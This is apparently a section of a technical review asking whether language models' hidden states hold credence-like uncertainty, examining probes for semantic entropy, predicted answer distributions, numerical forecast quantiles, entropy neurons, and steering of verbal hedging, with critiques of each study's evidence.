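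The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which makes it hard to detect a signal private to one model. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the disagreements are evenly split, a perfect predictor of one model's correctness would predict the other's with an AUROC of 0.80. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

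On these questions, a model's own hidden states did better by 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA and by 0.015 to 0.025 on HotpotQA. The advantage was significant for all four models. It was less consistent on Mintaka, a third factual set, and absent in mathematics. These figures are averages across layers. When each probe used its best layer, the advantage reached 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA.

The selection puts the outside probe at a disadvantage because, when Gemma knows an answer and Llama doesn't, any sign of knowledge in Gemma's hidden state points to the wrong prediction for Llama. But this disadvantage exists only if Gemma's hidden state contains information about Gemma's own knowledge, so it also supports the view that some of the signal is model-specific.

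The advantage was absent in early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15, as expected if it depends on retrieving facts. The yes-no shortcut in BioASQ was available in early layers. But the model-specific part is small. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, the familiarity of those concepts still accounted for a substantial part of the prediction on factual sets.

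Other studies also find that models share much of the signal. *FacLens* (2024) reports similar patterns across models in the hidden states that precede false answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested models of 3 to 72 billion parameters by having language models predict correctness directly, and found no systematic advantage when a model judged its own answers.

Some of this shared signal could still be part of a model's uncertainty. A person may doubt an answer because the subject is obscure, and that doubt is real even if anyone could have predicted it from the question. But a probe that detects only obscurity would give the same estimate whether or not the model knew the answer.

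The method of Ashuach and colleagues would work for semantic entropy if the probes were trained to predict entropy instead of their original label. Suppose Llama names St. Louis in all ten answers to the Olympics question, while Mistral's answers are split among three cities. Researchers could collect many questions on which the two models differ like this, including some where Llama's answers vary more, and try to predict Llama's entropy from each model's hidden states. If Llama's hidden states predicted it no better than Mistral's, Llama's semantic entropy probe would probably be reading the kind of question. If they predicted it clearly better, that would show that the probe also reads something specific to Llama.

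## Does the hidden state hold a distribution over answers or only its spread?

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time. The semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, and it would be the same if the percentages were swapped. A perfect forecast of semantic entropy would therefore not distinguish the two cases, even though the first suggests a high credence that Paris is the capital and the second a low one.

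Entropy doesn't determine how far the leading answer is ahead. If a model splits evenly between two answers, the entropy is 0.69 nats. It is also 0.69 nats if the model gives one answer 86.5% of the time and nine others 1.5% of the time each.

The output of a semantic entropy probe is one step further from a credence, because it is the probe's estimate of the probability that entropy is above a threshold. An output of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean the model is 90% sure of any answer. If the threshold is 1 nat, a perfect probe would give outputs near 0 both for a question that always gets the same answer and for one whose answers split evenly between two meanings. If the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5 nats and retrained the probe, its output for the second question would rise to near 1, even though the language model had not changed.

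Researchers have to read more than one number per question to find something like a credence. If the model answers with just "Paris" or "Lyon", the final layer's hidden state holds more than the spread, because it determines the first-token probabilities. It is unclear whether the hidden state also holds more than the spread when the first token doesn't settle the answer, as with New York and New Orleans, or a city named at the end of a sentence.

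### A map of possible answers

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict where a language model's answers will fall in an embedding space. A separate embedding model converts each answer into a vector in this space, placing answers with similar meanings close together. The team reduced each vector to 16 or 32 numbers, keeping the directions in which the answers varied most.

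For each of 4,000 training questions, they saved the hidden state $h$ at the token before generation, from a single layer, and sampled 32 answers at temperature 1. The network takes $h$ and produces a mixture density, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped humps:

$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(h)\, \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_k(h),\, \sigma_k^2(h)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a point on the map. Hump $k$ is centred at $\mu_k$, with its width in each direction given by $\sigma_k$ and its weight by $\pi_k$. The weights add up to 1. Training raises the average of $\ln q$ over the sampled answers, which makes the density high where those answers fell. For the question about the 1904 Olympics, an ideal network would put humps at St. Louis, Chicago and Paris, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

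Phillips and colleagues measure the spread of this density by its Rényi entropy of order 2, because that has an exact formula for mixtures:

$$H_2 = -\ln \int q(z \mid h)^2\, dz$$

For distinct answers with probabilities $p_k$, the order-2 Rényi entropy is $-\ln \sum p_k^2$, where the sum is the chance that two independently sampled answers match. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that chance is 0.54 and the entropy is 0.62 nats.

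The network can also score a particular answer by the density at that answer's vector. Phillips and colleagues only compare these densities, which are not probabilities. The probability of St. Louis would be the density integrated over the whole region of vectors that mean St. Louis, and computing it would require a boundary around that region.

### Telling one answer from another

The team tested seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 1,000 from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. They kept only the MMLU questions that make sense without the answer options.

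They first checked whether the density was higher at the model's answer to the question than at its answer to another, randomly chosen one. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99 for every model on both sets. When they used the density to separate right answers from wrong ones, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.62. In a third test, they picked the option with the highest density from the four for each MMLU question. This was right 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The table shows the MMLU results.

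| Model | Own answer against another question's (AUROC) | Right against wrong (AUROC) | Right option picked from four | Model's accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 33% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 | 0.57 | 31% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.58 | 34% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.52 | 35% | 36% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.97 | 0.53 | 36% | 40% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 0.53 | 33% | 47% |
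| Gemma-3-4B | 0.92 | 0.55 | 29% | 40% |

The network can score highly on the first test with very little detail about the answer. Suppose answers come in ten equally common types, such as years, cities and film titles, and the network predicts only the type. A random answer has the wrong type 90% of the time, so the network ranks those pairs correctly and guesses on the other 10%. Its AUROC would be 0.95, even though it could not distinguish St. Louis from Chicago.

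Separating right answers from wrong ones is too harsh a test of the density, because even a density that perfectly described the model's answers would be high for a false answer the model gives consistently. Still, Gabriel and Wang found that agreement among samples predicts correctness fairly well on trivia, so an accurate density should score higher than 0.56 to 0.62 on TriviaQA. Phillips and colleagues attribute the low scores to predicting the density from the question alone, without sampling.

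They note that for Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, the score for picking among four options approaches the model's accuracy without options. This comparison is too generous, because guessing raises only the four-option score. If Ministral knew 40% of the answers and guessed among the four options for the rest, it would score 55%. The density's 36% is equivalent to knowing 15% of the answers and guessing the rest. For the other six models, the equivalent share of known answers is between 6% and 13%.

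The option test also scores the density against the correct answer instead of the answer the model usually gives. If a model usually answers Chicago and that is wrong, a faithful density should be highest at Chicago, but the test would mark it wrong. A better test would check whether the density is highest at the option the model names most often when sampled. Swapping the hidden states of different questions would also show how often the density picks the right option without any information about the question. Phillips and colleagues report neither check.

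### How much comes from the spread alone

Phillips and colleagues also compared several ways of predicting, before the model answers, whether its answer will be wrong. The AUROCs below are averages over the seven models.

| Method | Samples needed per new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Accuracy probe | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
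| Spread of the predicted density | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Spread of the sampled answers on the map | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |

On TriviaQA, the density does worse than an ordinary semantic entropy probe, which learns only one high or low label per question. Part of the gap comes from the map. Keeping 128 numbers per answer instead of 16 made the spread of the sampled answers a better predictor of mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.757, but the network's own AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.703. The finer map contained useful detail that the network could not predict from the hidden state.

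The density's overall spread predicts mistakes on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.71, while its height at the model's actual answer predicts them with an average AUROC of only 0.58. If the distribution were accurate, the two should perform about equally well, because a model that spreads its answers widely also gives each one a small share. The gap suggests that the network recovers how widely the answers vary better than how likely any one is. The comparison isn't exact, because the team used 16 numbers per answer for the spread and 32 for the height.

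The number of humps has little effect on how well the networks predict mistakes. A network with one hump can predict a centre and a width but cannot represent two rival answers. If a model is split between St. Louis and Chicago, the single hump has to cover both and may be highest at a point that means neither. On TriviaQA, networks with one hump still predicted mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.648, against 0.666 for networks with ten. For Ministral, which had the highest AUROC of the seven models, the best network had a single hump. Most of the success in predicting mistakes therefore doesn't depend on representing rival answers separately.

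The network predicts even the spread only loosely. Across 16 versions of the network, the average rank correlation between the predicted spread and the spread of the sampled answers was 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, 0.42 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.60 for Ministral. For Llama-3.2-3B, the predicted spread was nevertheless better than the sampled spread at identifying mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.67. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out sampling noise. If all 32 answers agree, the sampled spread is zero whether the question is easy or hard, but the network can still give the hard question a higher score. That would make the prediction more useful, but it may also mean that the network has partly learned to recognise difficult questions.

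The published scores also come from the best network for each model. For Qwen3-4B, the best of the 16 versions had an AUROC of 0.70, and the average was 0.66.

The best evidence that the density captures more than spread comes from its average. For Ministral, the team tested whether this average or the vector of one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 was closer to the centre of the 32 sampled answers. The density's average was closer on 58% of questions, and on 77% of those that the model got wrong. The hidden state thus contains information about where the answers will lie. But a single answer is a poor estimate of the centre when answers scatter, so even a rough prediction of the topic could often be closer.

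Networks trained on one question set and tested on the other were modestly worse at predicting mistakes. Averaged over the three models tested, AUROC fell by 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on MMLU. Scores for recognising the model's own answer fell further, from 0.94–0.98 to 0.75–0.84. These scores are still well above chance, so the networks learned something general, but some of what they learned about the location of answers seems to apply only to the kinds of question they were trained on.

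### Numerical forecasts

The evidence for a distribution is better when the answers are numbers. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B lists of numbers and had it predict the next number in each. The model writes each digit as a separate token, so 7 and 7,000 begin with the same token, and the first token carries little information about a number's size. For each list, they sampled 100 forecasts and saved the hidden states at the last input token from the final eight layers.

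They trained neural networks to predict seven quantiles of the forecasts. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the number below which a share $\tau$ of the forecasts fall. Training penalises a guess $\hat{q}$ according to its distance from each sampled forecast $y$:

$$\max\big(\tau(y - \hat{q}),\; (1-\tau)(\hat{q} - y)\big)$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss is 0.95 for a guess one unit below a forecast and 0.05 for a guess one unit above it, so the guess with the lowest average loss exceeds 95% of the forecasts. Because the numbers ranged from thousandths to thousands, each network first estimates the order of magnitude and then the value at that scale.

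Quantiles are closer to credences than entropy is. If the 25% quantile is 12, the model forecasts a number below 12 a quarter of the time, which one could read as a credence of 0.25 that the next number will be below 12. Quantiles also distinguish forecasts clustered around 10 from forecasts clustered equally tightly around 90, which entropy cannot do.

To check the predicted quantiles, Piskorz and colleagues measured the share of the model's forecasts that fell between the 5% and 95% quantiles. Accurate quantiles would give a share of 90%.

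| Training data | Test data | Forecasts inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | New series of the same kinds | 90.5–91.3% |
| Real series from 31 data sets | New series from the same data sets | 88.5% |
| Real series from about four fifths of the data sets | The remaining data sets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series | Real series | 67.7% |

The intervals are accurate on familiar data but too narrow on new data. The first two rows may slightly overstate their accuracy because the team cut many stretches from each long series and divided them at random between training and testing, so some test stretches probably overlap with training ones. The 82.1% is a better guide to accuracy on new real-world data.

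An average of 90% could result from intervals that are too wide for some series and too narrow for others. This is probably not the main explanation, because the predicted width of the middle half of the forecasts closely followed the sampled width across series. Predictions are less accurate at the extremes. On the data with the smallest scale, where typical forecasts lie between −1 and 1, the average error was 0.05 for the median, about 0.15 for the quartiles and about 0.6 for the outermost quantiles. Some of the error in the outermost quantiles comes from the labels, since only two or three of 100 forecasts lie beyond each one.

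The networks predicted the mean and median of the forecasts more accurately than they predicted the number the model writes by greedy decoding, with mean squared errors of 0.006 for the mean and median and 0.015 for the greedy number on the same data. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy number is partly a by-product of choosing one digit at a time. If so, the hidden state contains better information about the whole distribution than about the greedy number.

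These results may not carry over to factual questions. Because numbers are ordered, a centre and a width often describe most of a distribution over them. If the question is which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, the model's answers might include St. Louis, Chicago and Paris, which have no such order, so a description of the distribution has to give each city its own probability. The model also has to recall the host from training, whereas a list of numbers contains most of what it needs to forecast the next one.

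### What the networks could work out for themselves

Both teams used non-linear probes. Phillips and colleagues' probes have between 600,000 and 10 million parameters, and the first layer of a network in the numerical study has about 17 million weights. Hewitt and Liang used a control task to show that even a small neural network can easily learn arbitrary labels. When probes are this flexible, accurate predictions show that the hidden state contains the information needed to compute a distribution, but not that the language model has computed it.

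If a hidden state represents the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?", a network trained on it may learn that the answer will be a large city. Similarly, if a hidden state represents the last few numbers in a list, a network may be able to use them to make its own forecast, which would resemble the model's forecast whenever both were sensible.

The same networks should therefore also be trained on inputs that don't come from the language model. For factual questions, the input could be an embedding of the question's text, and for forecasts, the list of numbers itself. Neither team reports such a control. Piskorz and colleagues compare their networks with simple rules, such as guessing the average of the list. That rule predicted the greedy number with a mean squared error of 0.065, compared with 0.015 for their networks, but a network trained on the lists could do much better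 than the rule. The most informative cases would be lists where the language model makes a poor forecast, because only a network that reads the model's forecast should reproduce the mistake.

The failures are also hard to interpret. Phillips and colleagues found that larger networks did no better than smaller ones, and they conclude that the hidden state they used contains little more information to extract. That is plausible for a single layer, but too little training data could have the same effect. When they gave the networks hidden states from three layers instead of one, the average AUROC rose by 0.014 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.018 for Ministral but fell by 0.032 for Qwen3-4B. They attribute the fall to overfitting, which is consistent with 4,000 questions being too few.

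Results also depend on the probe's design. When Piskorz and colleagues replaced their networks with plain ones that did not estimate the order of magnitude separately, the mean squared error for the greedy number rose from 0.015 to 0.026. They warn that a negative result may reflect the limits of the probe, which could also explain the weak scores on MMLU's four options.

### The probability of one meaning

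The predictor in *Beyond Tokens* estimates the probability of one particular meaning, so its output has the form of a credence. Reasoning models worked through problems in steps, and at each point the researchers sampled 20 possible next steps and grouped them by meaning. Each step's label was the share of samples in its group, so a step whose meaning appeared in 14 of the 20 samples was labeled 0.7. A three-layer neural network learned to predict this share from the model's hidden states, averaged over the step's tokens.

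The paper reports how well these predictions work in speculative decoding, but not how accurate they are. A model with 1.5 billion parameters drafts a step for a model with 32 billion, and a predictor for each model estimates the probability that the model gives to the step's meaning. If this probability is $p$ for the larger model and $q$ for the smaller one, the program accepts the draft with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. Otherwise the larger model writes the step itself.

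When the researchers replaced the predictions with random numbers, the share of problems solved with DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 89% to 78% on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 57% to 31% on GPQA-D, a set of hard science questions. The predictions therefore contain useful information about the steps. They also transfer fairly well from mathematics to science. With a predictor trained on mathematics, 55% of the GPQA-D questions were still solved.

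This is weaker evidence of stored probabilities than it seems, because the predictor reads the hidden states while the model is processing the drafted step, when that step's meaning is already part of the input. Someone who can't recall the host of the 1904 Olympics may still find St. Louis more plausible than Oslo when offered both. Similarly, hidden states could distinguish a likely step from an unlikely one without containing a list of possible steps beforehand.

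The model also computes the probability of each token in the step in the same pass. The predictor might depend largely on these probabilities, and the paper reports no comparison that would show how much the predictor adds to them. Many steps, such as a decision to try another method, contain no claim that could be true or false. A model's distribution over final answers can also shift as it reasons, so a probability read at one step may not hold at the next.

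### Stored probabilities or an outline?

For factual questions, the hidden state seems to hold a rough outline of the possible answers rather than a probability for each one. Before the model answers, the hidden state contains enough information to predict roughly what the answers will be about and, less reliably, how widely they will vary. This explains why a network can nearly always tell the model's answer from an answer to another question but does little better than chance with four plausible options, and why a distribution with one peak works almost as well as one with ten.

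The outline still provides more information than semantic entropy. If it shows that the answers will be American cities, it rules out many propositions. But a credence that St. Louis was the host requires distinguishing St. Louis from Chicago. Phillips and colleagues call their density a "semantic belief state" but don't show that it can reliably make this distinction. The case for a distribution is much stronger for numerical forecasts, although the network may do some of the forecasting.

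None of this shows that finer probabilities are absent. The networks for factual answers mostly read layers well before the final one. For TriviaQA, the chosen layer was near the middle or somewhat later for six of the seven models. The exception was Ministral, at layer 34 of 36, which also had the highest correlation between predicted and sampled spread among the three models with published correlations. That could be a coincidence, or late layers may hold more detail about the answers.

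A more direct test would adapt Ashuach and colleagues' comparison between models to questions on which two models have the same semantic entropy but different most frequent answers. For example, Llama might answer St. Louis nine times out of ten and Chicago once, while Mistral does the reverse. A linear probe would try to predict which city Llama gives more often, first from Llama's hidden states and then from Mistral's. All the answers would have to begin with the same words, so that the probe could not rely on first-token probabilities. An outline that contained only "American city, little variation" would be the same for both models. If the probe did clearly better with Llama's hidden states than with Mistral's on subjects it had not seen in training, Llama's hidden states would contain information about the probabilities of particular answers.

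## Does the model use the uncertainty that the probe reads?

Even if Llama's hidden state held separate probabilities for St. Louis, Chicago and Paris, they would count as credences on a functional account only if they guided what the model does. Use is also one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. Testing for it requires interventions, in which researchers change a hidden state or neuron during a run and see how the output differs.

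An intervention on a model's supposed uncertainty could have three kinds of effect:

- The model's answers become more or less varied in meaning.
- The model hedges or refuses more or less often.
- The model makes different choices, such as whether to look up the host city before answering.

A change in the spread of answers alone is weak evidence of a credence, as with the loaded die. A change in hedging would connect the hidden state to the confidence expressed in the model's answers. A change in the model's choices would be closest to the role a credence ordinarily plays.

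### Neurons that change semantic entropy

In the 2024 workshop paper *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, Han, Kossen and colleagues looked for the parts of the hidden state that matter most to a semantic entropy probe. They trained linear probes with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, $\sum_j |w_j|$. The standard probe's penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, which barely falls when a small weight shrinks further. Cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the squared penalty by only 0.00015 but lowers $\sum_j |w_j|$ by 0.01. An L1 penalty therefore pushes a weight to exactly zero if it contributes little to the probe's predictions.

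A very small set of neurons remained, where a neuron means a single number in the hidden state. Probes that used only these neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as probes that used every neuron. When Han and colleagues intervened on these neurons, the semantic entropy of the model's answers changed.

This indicates that some of what a probe can read helps to determine the spread, rather than only predicting it. The model may also store its uncertainty outside those neurons, because when several neurons carry the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others.

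An intervention that makes answers vary more may only have damaged the hidden state, because a disrupted model may name cities it would never otherwise consider. Damage is a less likely explanation if the intervention makes the model consistent on a question it usually answers in several ways. Even then, the model might have become more confident in one city, or it might only be choosing its next token less randomly.

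### Entropy neurons

Some neurons affect only how randomly the model chooses its next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) called them entropy neurons and compared their effect to raising the sampling temperature. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained the mechanism behind this effect in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

A neuron here is a unit in a layer's feed-forward block. It adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the strength of its activation. After the last layer, the model divides the hidden state by the standard deviation of its numbers, a step called layer normalisation. It then multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. Components of the hidden state in some directions have almost no effect on the logits, because $W$ shrinks them nearly to zero. GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, has about a dozen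 such directions, and the vectors that entropy neurons add lie almost entirely in them.

Let $v$ be the part of the hidden state in the ignored directions and $u$ the rest. If the two parts are at right angles and the numbers in each average zero, then

$$\text{logits} = \frac{W(u+v)}{s} \approx \frac{Wu}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2}{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. The vector $v$ adds almost nothing to any logit directly, but it increases $s$ and so shrinks all the logits. Compared with a state in which $v$ is zero, it divides them by $\sqrt{1 + \lVert v\rVert^2/\lVert u\rVert^2}$. If $v$ is 1.73 times as long as $u$, the logits halve, as they would at temperature 2. First-token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three cities would become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, with St. Louis still in the lead.

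To test this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average over ordinary text and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement with $s$ fixed at its original value. Fixing $s$ made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it. They also found similar neurons in Llama-2-7B, one of the models that Kossen and colleagues probed. Changing these neurons altered the entropy of the next token but had little effect on which token was most likely.

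Raising the temperature to 2 produces the same flatter distribution, but it gives no reason to think the model has become less confident in St. Louis. Rescaling also halves the log odds between every pair of answers, including St. Louis over Chicago and Chicago over Paris. Evidence can change some of these odds without changing others. For example, someone who learns that the 1904 Games took place in the American Midwest can rule out Paris but has no reason to change the odds between St. Louis and Chicago.

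Still, the model adjusts this rescaling to the context. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model was much more confident during the repeat, and one entropy neuron became much more active. When the researchers held that neuron's activity at its earlier average, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model's confidence down. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron less active.

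Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. The neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. It therefore has a functional role, but a narrow one, because it produces general caution about the next token that isn't tied to any claim. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also warns that forcing such a neuron to a chosen value doesn't prove that the model uses it as a general uncertainty mechanism. In some cases, raising the activation even lowered the entropy.

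Entropy neurons also affect answers to questions. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), setting 30 of them to their average activation consistently lowered the entropy of answers on CoQA, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer changed almost nothing. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), disabling entropy neurons made models copy a passage in the prompt more often when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. In Phi-1.5, disabling them changed the source of the answers about as much as the most disruptive 1% of random sets of neurons did.

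The shift towards copying was small, with scores between 2% and 6.2% across four models. But pure rescaling can't change which token is most likely, so if the models answered by greedy decoding, these neurons must also have favoured some tokens over others.

Semantic entropy probes might rely partly on entropy neurons. These neurons write to a few fixed directions in the final hidden state, where a linear probe can easily read them, and the pooled probes for Llama-2-7B used the model's last five layers. Researchers could remove those directions from the hidden state and retrain the probe. A large fall in AUROC would suggest that the probe had been reading how randomly the model was about to choose its next token. The probe is less likely to rely on this for long answers, where the first token reveals little about the rest of the answer.

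### Hedging and refusal

A model can give varied answers without expressing doubt. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares semantic entropy with how much doubt the model expresses in words. For example, a model asked for the 29th largest city in England might reply "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", and the second reply should leave a listener less sure. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B to score each sampled answer for expressed doubt, then averaged the scores for each question.

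They then looked for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to hedging. At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of the question and subtracted the average for questions with confident answers from the average for questions with hedged ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the hedging direction $r$. To test whether it affects the output, they added a multiple of it to the hidden states at every token:

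$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B hedged more when $\alpha$ was positive and less when it was negative, although Qwen was much less sensitive. This held on TriviaQA, NQ Open and PopQA, and the direction found on TriviaQA also controlled hedging on the other two datasets. Researchers can therefore read a direction in the hidden states before the first token and use it to control how much doubt a model expresses.

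But that direction comes from examples of hedging, which often doesn't match semantic entropy. The table gives averages over the three question sets, and the disagreement column shows how often one measure was high while the other was low.

| Model | Correlation between hedging and semantic entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 39.5% |
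| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 | 16.9% |

If the two measures were unrelated and half the questions were high on each, they would disagree 50% of the time. On PopQA, they disagreed between 47% and 51% of the time for the three smaller models.

Some of the disagreement comes from refusals, since repeated refusals express a lot of doubt but have low semantic entropy. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42.8% of PopQA questions, which may help explain its correlation of only 0.05 there. But Mistral refused only 15.4% and still had a correlation of 0.15. Ji and colleagues also found many wrong answers with high semantic entropy but little hedging.

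If these models used the state behind their semantic entropy to decide when to hedge, the two measures should agree more often, unless something else suppressed the hedging. Training that rewards confident-sounding answers could do that. The correlation is higher for the larger Llama model, so the link may strengthen with capability, but this is a single comparison, and all four models date from 2024.

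The two measures also identify different mistakes. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy detected Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for hedging. On PopQA, hedging detected Qwen's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, while semantic entropy was barely better than chance at 0.53.

Ji and colleagues next used the hedging direction to reduce confident mistakes. When a detector flagged a likely wrong answer, their program set the strength of the intervention to

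$$\alpha = \min\big(\max(\text{SE} - \text{VU},\, 0),\; \alpha_{\max}\big)$$

where SE is semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, VU is the hedging score, and $\alpha_{\max}$ is an upper limit. A model whose answers varied widely but sounded certain got a strong push towards hedging, while one that already hedged enough got none.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
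|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Random vectors had some of the same effect. On NQ Open, they reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 35.2%, compared with 26.2% for the hedging direction. The gap was much smaller on TriviaQA, where random vectors reduced them from 23.3% to 20.1% and the hedging direction to 19.0%. But random vectors barely changed how much doubt the model expressed. On NQ Open, the average hedging score for wrong answers rose from 0.37 to 0.38 with random vectors and to 0.54 with the hedging direction.

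The experiment shows that researchers can control hedging, but not that the model bases its hedging on semantic entropy. The researchers' program compares the measures of hedging and semantic entropy, then sets the strength of the intervention accordingly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two measures rose from 0.34 to 0.55 after the intervention, which is expected because the program was designed to bring them together.

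### A readable state with little effect

Researchers can sometimes read a quantity from a hidden state even though changing that part of the state has almost no effect. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found an example in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They grouped hidden states by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and averaged the states in each group. The averages formed a curve ordered from low to high entropy, so the hidden states contained information about entropy.

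They then pushed the model's hidden states towards each point on the curve. The target entropies ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats, but the output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. If the direction controlled entropy, each extra nat in the target would raise the output entropy by about one nat. The measured increases were 0.011 nats in chats and 0.035 nats on web text.

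A different quantity, the surprise of the token just read, did affect the output. Surprise is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token before reading it. Pushing hidden states towards those that normally follow surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Over a similar range of targets, the output entropy changed by roughly as much as the target did.

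The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team changed layers 4 to 20 in the entropy test and layers 0 to 39 in the surprise test. Changing the entropy direction in later layers might have had more effect. The test also used the entropy of a single token, not semantic entropy, so the result doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' finding that certain neurons affect semantic entropy.

G. and Lindsey also found a state that forms before the answer and does guide a later judgment. They gave the model an open prompt, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and wrote the first few words of its answer themselves, for example "Haggis is". The model finished the answer and then judged whether someone else had written the opening. In five subject areas, it gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had.

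A language model stores vectors, called keys and values, that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers next replaced the keys and values for the open prompt with those from a prompt that specifically asked about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subject areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the judgment. The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with a stored plan.

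That judgment did not depend on the directions for entropy and surprise. When the researchers applied only the part of the change that lay in those directions, the judgment stayed the same, and applying only the rest reproduced the whole effect. But the task was to recognise outside text, so a model might still use those directions when someone asks how sure it is of an answer.

### Uncertainty in agents

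Agents have more opportunities to act on uncertainty, because they can search again or check a source before answering. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* argues that uncertainty often gets lost when one part of an agent passes its work to another. Suppose the first part gives three search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. In both cases it sends only the most probable query, so the next part has no information about whether the choice was firm or nearly tied.

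To measure this loss, the researchers trained predictors to predict whether the first model's answers had high or low semantic entropy. Each predictor received the final answer, either alone or with one extra source of information.

| Information passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
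| Answer and information from the hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracies overstate how well the predictors perform. Under the strict definition the paper uses elsewhere, about 79% of the questions have high entropy. If the predictors used the same labels, always guessing "high" would match the accuracy in the third row and beat the first two. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it is still clearly higher for the hidden state.

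The last row is essentially another successful probe. It shows that the hidden state contains information missing from the answer, but the predictor is a separate classifier, so the result doesn't show that the agent uses that information. The paper also reports that models taking over another model's work were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal. So models can respond to an uncertainty signal they are given, which is different from acting on their own uncertainty.

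This loss mainly affects agents whose parts exchange only text. If a single model carries out every step in one continuous run, later steps can use the stored keys and values from earlier ones. G. and Lindsey's experiment shows that a model can use a stored plan this way. It is an open question whether a model can also use its uncertainty about a search query or a host city this way.

### Testing the probe's direction

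None of the studies discussed here changes hidden states along the direction that a semantic entropy probe reads before generation and then measures the effect on hedging, refusal or the decision to search. Ji and colleagues come closest. They trained probes for both semantic entropy and hedging on hidden states at the last token of the question, but steered only along the hedging direction.

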